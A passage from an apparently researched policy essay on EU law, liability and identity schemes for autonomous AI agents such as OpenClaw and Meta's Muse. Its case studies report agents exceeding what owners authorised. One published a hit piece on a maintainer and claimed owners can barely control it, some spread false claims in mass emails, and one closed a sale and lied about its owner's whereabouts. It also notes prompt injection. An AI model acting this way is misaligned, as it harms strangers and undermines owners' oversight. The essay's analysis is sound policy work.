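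The Act never uses the word "agent", and the European Commission decided against adding it in the amendment, according to Conventus Law. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) do cover agents, and require an agent that handles correspondence or makes bookings to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't predict whether the agent will interact with people, it must build and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely.

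The Commission's example for email is an AI label at the top of the message. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is the word "assistant". An account called "Ruth's assistant" would therefore also have to mention AI.

The guidelines aren't binding. Article 50(1) requires that people be told they are dealing with AI, and the Commission interprets this to include a duty to name the person behind the agent. The EU's Court of Justice could decide that "I am an AI agent" is enough, in which case the guesthouse keeper wouldn't learn whose agent wrote to him.

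An approval step complicates disclosure. The Commission doesn't require a label on AI text that a person has properly reviewed and sent, but it warns providers not to rely on the mere possibility of human review. The message is arguably Ruth's if she reads Muse's draft carefully before sending it, but probably not if she taps "approve" without reading. Meta can't easily tell whether she read it, so labelling every message would be the safer design.

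Companies outside Europe have to comply if people in the EU use their system's output, although the Commission makes an exception for incidental or unforeseeable use. Muse is on sale in the United States, but its agent books travel, so the company can foresee that it will email businesses in the EU, such as a guesthouse in Porto.

Article 50(2) separately requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images and sound. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply. National authorities do most of the enforcement. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, but none of that money would go to the keeper.

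### Private owners and self-built agents

Under the AI Act, a "deployer" is a person or organisation using an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is for a personal, non-professional activity. The Commission treats an activity as professional if it regularly earns the person money. Ruth is therefore not a deployer when her agent chases a deposit from her own holiday, but she would be if she rented out rooms and her agent chased her guests for money.

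This would change less than it seems to, because Article 50 doesn't require deployers to label ordinary email. Their duties cover deepfakes, systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data, and published text on matters of public interest. The provider must make sure an agent identifies itself, and it is hard to say who the provider of a self-built agent is.

The provider could be Ruth. Under the Act, a provider can be an individual who develops an AI system and puts it into service under her own name, even free of charge, and the exclusion for private use covers only the obligations of deployers. On a literal reading, Ruth has no duties if she only uses an agent privately, but she takes on a duty if she assembles it herself. However, the Commission's example of a provider that builds a system for its own use is a company or public body. It would also be odd for the Act to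 exempt private users but impose duties on them for following a set-up guide.

The OpenClaw project might also have duties under Article 50. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to that article, but the Commission says the article doesn't cover free components that aren't AI systems on their own. An AI system must infer from its input what to produce, and OpenClaw can't do that until the owner connects a model. But its set-up program finds a model and leaves the owner with a working agent, so the project supplies much more than a component.

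The model provider seems to have no duty under Article 50, because the article applies to systems rather than models. The Commission only encourages model providers to help with disclosure. It is therefore quite possible that Article 50 requires nobody to label the email from Ruth's agent.

Makers of the most capable models have other duties. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the Dutch government told parliament that these companies must identify and reduce systemic risks, and that far-reaching autonomy could create such risks. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under a voluntary code, the companies also test how a model behaves when it has tools and a goal. But a systemic risk is one with significant effects on the European market or on society. A single false demand for 180 euros falls far short of that, though thousands of them caused by a flaw in one model might not.

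### Data protection at home

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar gap. Under Article 2(2)(c), it doesn't apply to an individual who handles personal data in a purely personal or household activity. If Ruth lived in the EU, her agent's notes about her friends would probably be exempt, as an address book is, so her friends couldn't use the GDPR to make her delete the notes.

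The Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it refused to apply an earlier version to a Swedish church volunteer who had described her colleagues on a web page, because anyone could read the page. In *Ryneš* (2014), it refused again, for a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. If Ruth's agent publishes a review that names the keeper, she is probably outside the exemption and responsible for the data. A private email to him is more likely to be exempt.

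The GDPR's household exemption protects Ruth but not her suppliers. According to the GDPR's recitals, which explain its purpose, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for such private processing. Meta therefore can't rely on the exemption for data that Muse handles in Meta's cloud. The OpenClaw project may not be responsible for any data, since everything can stay on the owner's machine.

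### The new Product Liability Directive

Article 50 and the GDPR mostly regulate suppliers' conduct, while the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, even without proof of fault. It counts software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect.

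Several of its rules suit agents well. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person, or pay them less because a third party contributed to the damage. With an agent, that third party could be a stranger who planted an instruction or an owner who chose careless settings. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove, a court must presume the defect once the claimant shows it is likely.

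The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected on 7 May. Member states have until 9 December to pass their own laws, and many will be late. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October, as *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported, but Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

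Portugal, where the keeper lives, had made no known progress by late summer. Until a country acts, an injured person generally can't sue a private company directly under a directive, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

Even if Portugal acted on time, the directive wouldn't help him much, because it covers only certain kinds of damage. The examples below assume that a defect in a commercial agent caused the harm.

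| What the agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Gets the keeper to pay 180 euros he doesn't owe | No, the loss is purely financial |
| Wipes the guesthouse's booking records | No, the data are for professional use |
| Deletes a friend's family photos from a shared folder | Yes, unless the friend can restore them at no cost |
| Turns off the heating, so that a burst pipe ruins a neighbour's carpet | Yes, this is damage to property |
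| Causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes, this counts as personal injury |
| Reveals a friend's health problems | No, but data protection law may help |

Most of what an agent does by email falls in the first row. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and it presumes in principle that a non-profit's supply is not commercial. This exclusion probably covers the foundation that runs OpenClaw. If a start-up builds OpenClaw into an agent that it sells, the start-up is liable for defects in the free code too. Ruth built an agent for herself and didn't sell it, so she hasn't placed a product on the market.

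A paid model is still a commercial product, so its provider could face a claim. The claimant would have to show that the defect was in the model and not in Ruth's instructions or settings. It also isn't obvious that the public is entitled to expect a language model never to misread an old booking.

### The Dutch warning

On 12 February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority warned of serious security risks in agents such as OpenClaw. It called OpenClaw a "Trojan horse" and urged people and companies to keep such tools off sensitive systems, according to MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026). The advice was sound but mainly concerned the owner's own files and accounts. It also left owners to decide which systems were sensitive, and the case for supplier duties is that many owners can't judge this well. Changing a default in the software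 would have reached people who never read the warning.

### Free software with no company behind it

The most obvious objection is that the agents most in need of safeguards may have no supplier to regulate. Ruth can download a model whose files are public, run it at home and use free code to turn it into an agent. If a regulator made OpenClaw require approval for every payment, anyone could publish a copy without that step.

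Supporters of supplier duties can reply that a default safeguard is useful even if owners can remove it. Most owners aren't trying to evade anything, and an owner who has to delete a safeguard at least learns that it was there. When an owner has a coding assistant write the connecting code, the assistant's supplier could also make it include an approval step unless the owner asks to leave it out.

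The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, covers open-source software only if someone supplies it commercially, according to the European Commission. But it also creates lighter duties for "stewards", organisations that support open-source projects used in commercial products. Stewards must have a policy for secure development and for handling flaws, according to the text in Prighter's *Obligations of open-source software stewards*. The foundation behind OpenClaw may be a steward. These security duties could lead to fewer hijacked agents, but they do not address ordinary mistakes by an uncompromised agent, such as misreading a booking.

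### Agents that use several models

An owner can also split an agent's work across providers. Suppose one company's model processes Ruth's old bookings and wrongly lists a deposit as owed to her by the guesthouse, and another company's model turns this into a firm letter. The first provider never sees a threat, and the second sees an ordinary request to write to a debtor because it can't know that the debt doesn't exist. Gardhouse and colleagues make the related point that model providers can't foresee risks that arise only from a particular combination of tools and settings.

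This is a good reason not to rely on model providers alone. It is a weaker argument against duties for frameworks, because in OpenClaw everything passes through the gateway, the program that connects the models to the chat apps and tools. Jin and colleagues call it the central coordination point and a key trust boundary. Whichever model wrote the text, a gateway can hold a message, count the day's messages or add a label. It can't determine whether the debt is real, though Ruth might be able to.

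Written rules for the model are a poor substitute for limits in the gateway's code. One of the IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed noticed that an agent could break its rules, and said its constraints were therefore "not really constraints". A limit in the gateway's code applies even when the model breaks its written rules, although an agent that can run any command on the same computer may find a way around it.

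### Owners who would switch to looser software

Strict defaults also have a drawback for users. Lee and colleagues found that developers often made agents safer by making them less autonomous, which takes away some of what users wanted. OpenClaw's move to running commands without approval suggests that convenience matters to its users too. If a strict framework annoys users enough, they may switch to one with no safeguards.

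The earlier example of an owner whose agent sends 200 messages a week gives some idea of how many owners would have to leave before a default check increased average harm. Reading the 20 riskiest messages properly cut expected harm from 100 dollars a week to 28. Suppose a framework made that check the default, and a share *s* of owners moved to software that caused twice the original harm, or 200 dollars a week. Average harm would be 28 × (1 − *s*) + 200 × *s*, which stays below 100 until about 42% of owners have left. If the looser software were no worse than unchecked OpenClaw, the default would reduce harm as long as some owners stayed.

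This assumes that the owners who stay read the 20 messages. If they tap "approve" out of habit, the benefit shrinks and it would take fewer departures to cancel it. This also assumes that careless owners are no more likely to leave than careful ones, but they probably are more likely.

The objection is therefore strongest against defaults that constantly interrupt people. An owner asked about all 200 messages would learn to stop reading the prompts. She has less reason to leave a framework that asks only about demands, accusations and commitments, and caps the rest.

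## The view that every agent should be traceable to a person

A cap on messages limits how many strangers an agent can bother, but it doesn't help people the agent has already harmed find its owner. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library matplotlib. Nothing about the agent's accounts showed who owned it.

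Some people conclude from cases like this that every agent should be traceable to a person. Most of them would accept a record held by someone trustworthy, who could open it or act on it when an agent does harm, and few want owners' names made public.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The agent, using a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun, offered matplotlib a small speed improvement for a task the project had marked as suitable for newcomers. Maintainers were already struggling with a surge of poor contributions from coding agents and had adopted a policy requiring human involvement, so Shambaugh closed the pull request. Willison (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping. The agent later posted an apology but kept submitting code to other projects.

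Shambaugh investigated the case in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. A reader showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. The account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and it published the attack eight hours in.

The owner then wrote to him anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the owner's personal data from leaking, and it switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything it did. The owner said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. Most of their messages to the agent were five to ten words long. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually answered with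 something like "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the angry reaction to the attack, they told it to "act more professional". They left it running for six more days and didn't explain why.

The owner also shared the agent's SOUL.md file, an altered version of OpenClaw's template. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. Under "The Only Real Rule", the agent was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". The file contained no instruction to attack anyone. The owner didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared, so the agent may have added or changed them itself.

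Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, because the research and writing happened too fast for a person and the owner and the agent had separately published matching copies of the file. He gave 20% to the possibility that the owner had ordered or approved the attack, since an anonymous person could have made up the whole account and Shambaugh had only GitHub's logs. He gave the remaining 5% to a human posing as an agent. This has some precedent, as a study from Tsinghua University estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, the discussion site for agents.

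These odds are Shambaugh's own judgement, and he was the target. Willison also noted that someone can easily prompt an agent to do this sort of thing while staying in full control. But Shambaugh needed to reach the owner whether the owner was careless or malicious.

He compared the attack with another wrong done to him that week. The news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed to him quotations that its reporter's AI tool had invented. The site retracted the article, the reporter apologised, and more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to be angry with. With MJ Rathbun, there was nobody to ask for a correction. "Without identity, who would we punish or know to ignore?" he wrote on The Shamblog. He called for rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and holding those owners liable, and said platforms should be required to enforce them.

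The way this case ended slightly weakens the argument. After the owner wrote to him, Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive, without his learning the owner's name. He most needed a way to contact the owner, and he got one only because the owner chose to come forward. GitHub's terms already made a human responsible for a machine account, but such a term doesn't give the person harmed a way to contact that human.

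### Signed requests to websites

The most advanced technical proposal, Web Bot Auth, deals with how an agent identifies itself to a website. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google wrote the current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

Signing requests relies on a pair of keys. The agent's supplier keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. With each request, the agent sends the address of its public key, the time it signed, an expiry time and a signature covering these details and the name of the website. The website fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks that the signature matches. It can then apply one rule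 to all requests linked to that address, such as a limit of 100 an hour.

The signature doesn't have to cover the rest of the request, so someone who intercepts a signature could reuse it on the same website until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. If a thief gets the secret key, the supplier can take down the public key, but websites may go on accepting the stolen key until their saved copies of the public key expire. The draft has no quicker way to revoke a key.

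This would be a big improvement on the easily copied line of text Amazon relies on, but it would have done little to help Shambaugh. According to the draft, a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", and an agent can abandon one address and start again at another. Meunier and Major designed the system for honest programs that want websites to recognise them. They advise against tying a key to an individual, because websites could use it to track that person.

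Web Bot Auth doesn't cover email either. Many mail hosts already sign outgoing messages, but these signatures authenticate the host's domain, not the writer. A signature on the demand to the guesthouse in Porto would show only which mail host sent it.

### One message under a signed delegation

A delegated token can carry more information, including who owns the agent and what it may do. Suppose the guesthouse keeper also takes bookings through a travel site where Ruth has an account, and she wants her agent to ask hosts about her old bookings. She logs in herself, so the agent never sees her password, and the site shows her which permissions the agent wants. If she agrees, the site issues a token with these contents and signs it:

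| Item | What the token contains |
|---|---|
| Owner | Ruth's customer number |
| Agent | A name for the agent and a fingerprint of its public key |
| Permission | Read past bookings; send up to ten messages a day to hosts she has stayed with |
| Where it works | This travel site only |
| Expiry | One hour after issue |

To write to the keeper, the agent sends the token and a new signature, made with its own secret key, that covers the request's type, destination address and time. The site checks that it signed the token, that the token hasn't expired and that the token permits this message. It also checks the agent's signature against the key named in the token, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The site delivers the message labelled as coming from a customer's AI agent. The keeper doesn't see Ruth's customer number, but if he reports the message, the site can trace it to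 her.

Ruth can cancel the permission in her account settings. The site then stops issuing new tokens, but the current one may work for up to an hour longer unless the site checks every request against a list of cancelled tokens. Checking every request takes more computing but stops the agent at once.

Most of the technology needed to trace agents already exists. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, lists OAuth 2.0, a widely used system for granting tokens, and an extension that ties a token to a key. Another extension allows detailed permissions like Ruth's. Agents that pass work to other agents are harder to handle. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that current systems have no standard way to distinguish two agents that use the same model in different contexts, and that an attacker could exploit this to reuse a trusted agent's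 identity where it doesn't belong.

Card networks use similar techniques. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has agents sign their requests so that shops can recognise the ones Visa has approved, and Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent. These credentials link an agent to a person fairly reliably, because a bank has already checked the cardholder's identity. But they exist only for purchases, and neither MJ Rathbun nor Ruth's agent was buying anything.

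None of these checks verifies that the guesthouse owes Ruth a deposit, so a false demand would carry a valid token. The keeper still benefits, because he can complain to a company that can stop the agent.

### Registers and personhood credentials

A register would extend this to agents that don't act through a platform both sides use. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. The owner registers the agent with an independent organisation and receives an identifier that works like a licence plate. A stranger learns from it only that somebody is responsible for the agent. The identifiers are "pairwise", which normally means that the agent shows a different one to each party, so that two recipients can't combine their records to profile its owner.

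Someone dealing with the agent could ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask the register for details such as which model the agent uses and what its owner has authorised it to do. A neutral third party would keep the sensitive information and disclose it only through a proper legal process after the agent had caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start building this from existing standards, without new legislation.

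A legal process is too slow and expensive for a false demand for 180 euros. The register could instead forward the keeper's complaint to Ruth without telling him who she is, and suspend her agent's identifier if she didn't reply within, say, three days. This is roughly what Shambaugh needed during the week he was publicly asking the owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a more ambitious register, with government involvement. They point out that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Their system would attach legal terms to each registered agent in a form that software could check before every action. They wrote mainly for large organisations, and few hobbyists would accept that much paperwork for a simple task such as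 sorting newsletters.

In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed a different approach, personhood credentials, which prove that an account belongs to a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, and signs one for them to keep on their phone. When they open an account on a website, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential without showing it. It also produces a code that is always the same for that person on that website but different on every other. The website can therefore limit each person to one account and stop anyone it bans from opening another.

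If GitHub had required such a credential, the owner of MJ Rathbun couldn't easily have returned with a new agent after a ban. Neither Shambaugh nor GitHub would have known who the owner was, because the design prevents even the issuer from linking an account to a person. A service can therefore use personhood credentials to keep an owner out, but not to hold them responsible for harm.

| Scheme | What the recipient or website learns | Who could identify the owner |
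|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Which published key signed the request | Possibly the agent's supplier |
| Delegated token | That a customer gave this agent certain permissions | The platform that issued the token |
| Card network credential | That the network recognises the agent | The cardholder's bank |
| Register with sealed records | An identifier, and details of the agent on request | The holder of the records, after a legal process |
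| Personhood credential | That one real person is behind the account | Nobody |

### NIST's project and current use

NIST is working on agent identity, though mostly for the benefit of companies. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to the consultancy IDMWORKS, and one of the initiative's three aims is research on identifying and authenticating agents. In the same month, NIST published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). A demonstration project will follow and, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, will focus on agents inside organisations that control both the agents and the systems they use.

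Ruth's agent is outside that focus. NIST's August post says consumer agents are harder, because a shop has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at ways to bind an agent's credentials to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. The post also says people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one. For OpenClaw, this probably means the set-up program itself would have to register the agent.

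Use of the protocol is patchy so far. *web-bot-auth*, a blog's guide to it, reports that OpenAI signs requests from Operator, its web-browsing agent, that Google is experimenting with signatures, and that Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and the hosting company Vercel can check them. The specification was still a working draft in September. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the federal government had no unified system for identifying its own AI agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

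*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) lists about ten organisations working on standards and finds less duplication among them than one might expect. But someone who gets an email from a self-built agent today has no common register to consult.

### Telling one agent from another

Shambaugh wanted to know who owned the agent. Someone dealing with it a month later might also want to know whether it was still the same agent, because its owner kept changing the model and it could rewrite its own instructions. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls the link to a human "thin" identity and uses "thick" identity to mean dividing AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, so that the law can tell one agent from another.

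They illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A man lets Claude speed up his home internet. It starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service running on GPT-7, sends out a cluster of small Qwen agents and coordinates with his Alexa. Three months later, the FBI turns up because his network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the version of Claude that authorised the connection. Thin identity would at least lead the investigators to the people who had sent each program, much as banks' identity checks tie a payment to a customer.

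Arbel and colleagues doubt that tracing an agent to a person is enough. That person may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. Even a careful owner can't foresee or watch every decision an agent makes, and watching them all would defeat the purpose of having an agent. They compare holding only owners liable to a legal system that could punish Walmart but not an employee who went on a murderous rampage. They would therefore penalise agents directly, for example by taking away money or computing power an agent needs for its goals.

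A penalty deters only if it falls on the right target. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care what happens to her sister, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. If the twins share all their goals, and each is happy as long as one of them succeeds, punishing only one won't deter either. The law would have to treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, and it would face the same problem with 17 copies of Claude.

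Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property and be sued, and its actions would count in law only if they carried its digital certificate. Because its owners would have to be identifiable, every certified action would be traceable to a human. Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. The AI systems in charge would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would share control only with systems that shared those goals, and companies that chose badly would go bankrupt.

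Hadfield and colleagues report that President Javier Milei of Argentina has proposed a law along these lines and that Delaware introduced a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July. They warn that owners could escape liability by shifting it onto an agent. If Ruth's agent were a separate company with 50 euros in its account, the guesthouse keeper might be worse off than he is now.

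The argument for penalising agents directly is more persuasive for a system that controls large sums for years than for a hobbyist's agent. MJ Rathbun had no known assets to lose. Its owner could have switched it off at any time, contrary to a comment the agent posted arguing that an owner can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. Thin identity would have given Shambaugh most of what he needed.

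Thick identity still matters to anyone who relies on an agent's record. If an agent behaves well for months and then gets a new model and a rewritten SOUL.md, its record is a poor guide to what it will do next, even though its owner hasn't changed. Hadfield and colleagues want registers to track copies and mergers for similar reasons. A register could also show when an agent's model or instructions last changed, without revealing the instructions.

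### Whistleblowers and pseudonymous users

Shambaugh found clues to the location and background of MJ Rathbun's owner but decided not to publish them, because he didn't want a witch hunt. The owner was already complaining about "the mob". If every agent carried its owner's name, a person whose agent made one mistake could face abuse far out of proportion to the harm.

Sealed records avoid that but still worry people with good reasons to hide their identity. A nurse, for example, might have her agent send journalists evidence of dangerous staffing levels under an invented name. The hospital could claim that the agent had defamed it and ask a court to open the register. Even if the court would probably refuse, she might not take the risk. American law gives weight to this concern. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets.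 The case concerned a woman who had handed out leaflets against a school tax.

One answer is that the nurse can still write anonymously without an agent. This works only if websites can tell her apart from an agent. An unregistered agent can pose as a person, so a website that enforces the rule will have to ask everybody to prove they are human. People who have never owned an agent would then lose some of their privacy because of other people's agents. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that identity systems can create this burden. Personhood credentials reduce it because they don't reveal a name, but people who lack the right documents or distrust the issuer could be shut out.

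A narrower rule would do less damage. It could apply only to agents that write to many strangers or handle money, which would leave out the nurse's agent and most private ones. Before anyone opened the sealed record identifying an agent's owner, a judge could require evidence of serious harm, and the owner could object anonymously. The anonymity objection is very strong against public names and universal identity checks, but weaker against a sealed record for an agent that sends 200 demands in a night.

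### Stolen, rented and hijacked credentials

NIST notes that people often leave agents' keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief who copies a key can act under the owner's identity, and a trace will then lead to the owner instead of the thief. Short-lived tokens tied to a key, as in Ruth's arrangement with the travel site, limit this risk, but a thief who controls her computer can use both the token and the key.

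Prompt injection causes a similar problem without any theft. If Ruth's agent follows a planted instruction, the resulting message carries a valid signature and can be traced to her. Tracing identifies the agent's owner but doesn't establish who was at fault for the message. Ruth is still the right person to contact first, because she can stop the agent and may have logs that show where the instruction came from.

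People may also rent out their credentials. Suppose a site allows one account per personhood credential, and people will lend theirs to spammers for 20 dollars each. A spammer who earns 50 dollars per account would still profit, but one who earns five would not. Lenders risk being kept off the site themselves if the spammer's account is banned, though some would accept that for a site they never use.

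People could get around a register by paying a front man with nothing worth suing for to register their agents in his name. The register's operator could limit the number of agents per person or ask for a deposit above a certain number, but either measure would inconvenience honest owners with many agents.

### Who controls the credentials

Some of the strongest supporters of traceability are companies that sell identity technology. The identity-checking company Persona (2026) told NIST that every action an agent takes should be traceable to the verified person or organisation that authorised it. SpruceID wants a chain of delegation that leads back to a responsible legal person. These companies may well be right, but a law requiring such checks would also bring them customers.

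Cloudflare helped write Web Bot Auth and also checks signatures for the many websites it protects. Anyone can publish a key, so Ruth could sign her agent's requests for little more than the price of a domain name. But each website decides which signatures to trust, and a busy shop may accept only those of a dozen well-known companies, which would shut out a hobbyist who follows the standard perfectly.

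Decentralised identifiers, which owners create and control themselves, would avoid a central gatekeeper. *Re* (astral100, 2026), a comment on NIST's concept paper, recommended adding them to the project, along with the protocol behind the social network Bluesky. They would let a website recognise the same agent over time. However, an identifier that Ruth issues to herself doesn't show the guesthouse keeper that she exists, so somebody still has to check. Several competing issuers, with published criteria and a right of appeal, would be safer than a single issuer, because an owner could try another if one refused.

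### Agents that never register

Owners who run freely available models at home can decline to register. Shambaugh noted a similar gap in chatbot filters. These often stopped the big companies' chatbots from discussing his case, but he pointed out that they won't restrain open models on people's own machines.

A register therefore depends on services turning away unregistered agents. Hadfield and colleagues compare this with the rules for people, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They suggest stricter checks for agents that open bank accounts or rent AI chips. Code and mail hosts could do something similar. GitHub hosted both MJ Rathbun's account and its blog, so one check there would have covered both the rejected code and the attack. A mail host could require an identifier only when software writes to more than, for example, 20 new addresses in a day.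 But platforms that punish agents for declaring themselves would undo much of this, because owners would have a reason not to register.

Determined swindlers would still get around these checks, as they do with checks on people, but careless owners would be more likely to comply. Ruth isn't hiding from anyone, and she would probably accept if OpenClaw's set-up program offered to register her agent. Even the owner of MJ Rathbun said the separate accounts were meant to protect personal data, and a sealed record could also have protected it.

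Almost nobody's agent has an identifier yet, so the guesthouse keeper can infer very little from a missing one. Treating messages without identifiers as suspicious would be reasonable once most honest agents had them.

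## How often agents harm people who never agreed to deal with them

One guesthouse keeper loses a morning dealing with a false demand for 180 euros. Whether that justifies restricting agents depends on how often such harm occurs. If agents rarely harm strangers, or do so no more often than people using ordinary software, restrictions would take a useful tool from many owners and protect hardly anyone. That would support the view that an agent is its owner's tool. If harm is common and falls mostly on strangers, owners have little reason of their own to prevent it, and the case for limits set by platforms, suppliers or the law is much stronger.

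Nobody has measured the rate, but the documented cases show how the harm happens. Agents send unwanted messages, reveal what other people said in confidence, make false statements, obey someone other than their owner, do things their owner didn't intend, and crowd shared channels. A single incident often involves two or three of these.

### Emails and texts nobody asked for

On Christmas Day 2025, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 wrote and sent an email to Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go, thanking him for decades of work. The agent was part of AI Village, an experiment in which the non-profit Sage gives several models a computer and an email account each and sets them goals. The goal that day was to do random acts of kindness. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the episode from the project's logs. Pike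 was the agent's third recipient that morning. The agent recorded the email as a success and began looking for a fourth recipient.

Pike wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he was so angry. Two other well-known programmers, Guido van Rossum and Dan Abramov, also complained. AI Village later wrote that its agents had interpreted the goal as "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers", according to It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*.

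The email came from a labelled account and included a notice that an AI had written it, but the disclosure did not prevent the offence. The model's name was also more prominent in the label than the names of the people running it, and Willison saw comments from people who blamed Anthropic, which was not involved in the experiment. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time, but he told the agents to stop and admitted that he should have done so sooner. Willison objected to letting agents email strangers without human review, however good the emails were. He also noticed that closing the agents' mail accounts wouldn't have been enough, because an agent with a browser can sign up for free webmail elsewhere.

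AI Village is a research project, but private owners have had similar trouble. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave OpenClaw access to iMessage, and it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed random contacts. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, replied that the project was unfinished and meant for "tech savvy people that know what they are doing" (The Star, *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, 2026). Boyd's contacts had no say in whether he was skilled enough to use it. In *My OpenClaw Randomly Messaged My Girlfriend*, Gu (2026) describes waking up to find that his agent had messaged his girlfriend on WhatsApp. He had recently moved his conversations with the agent from WhatsApp to Discord and thought he had done so correctly.

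### False statements sent in bulk

The AI Village agents had emailed strangers before. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks in 2025, and that most of the emails contained false claims. One of the agents had built a tool to help people find out which benefits they could claim. The charity Heifer International turned the tool down in separate replies to two agents, but one of those two told the other agents that the charity had "validated" it. The claim became more exaggerated in later emails, until another agent was telling charities that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, although that agent's own notes recorded the rejection.

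Only a few dozen of the emails reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. By December, an agent could find Pike's real address in the public records of a software project. A more capable agent may therefore mislead more people even if it makes fewer mistakes, because more of its messages reach someone. In the same experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful, so the choice of model matters too, though seven emails is a small sample.

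These agents exaggerated about their own work, but the attack on a matplotlib maintainer targeted a named person, who had to deal with it in public.

### Deals, bookings and a dating profile

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late in the evening, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew none of this, according to *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). The buyer had brought his wife and daughter and had no reason to suspect he was dealing with software (*Muse Said He Was Home*, Chatbots Behaving Badly).

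Muse's approval step for emails and purchases evidently didn't cover a sale arranged by Marketplace message. Robb had authorised much of what Muse did, since he had put it in charge of the conversation and given it the address as the pickup point, but he hadn't authorised it to close the deal or lie about where he was. Robb says that he then told Muse to stop sharing the address, but that it gave the address out again when he tested it with friends.

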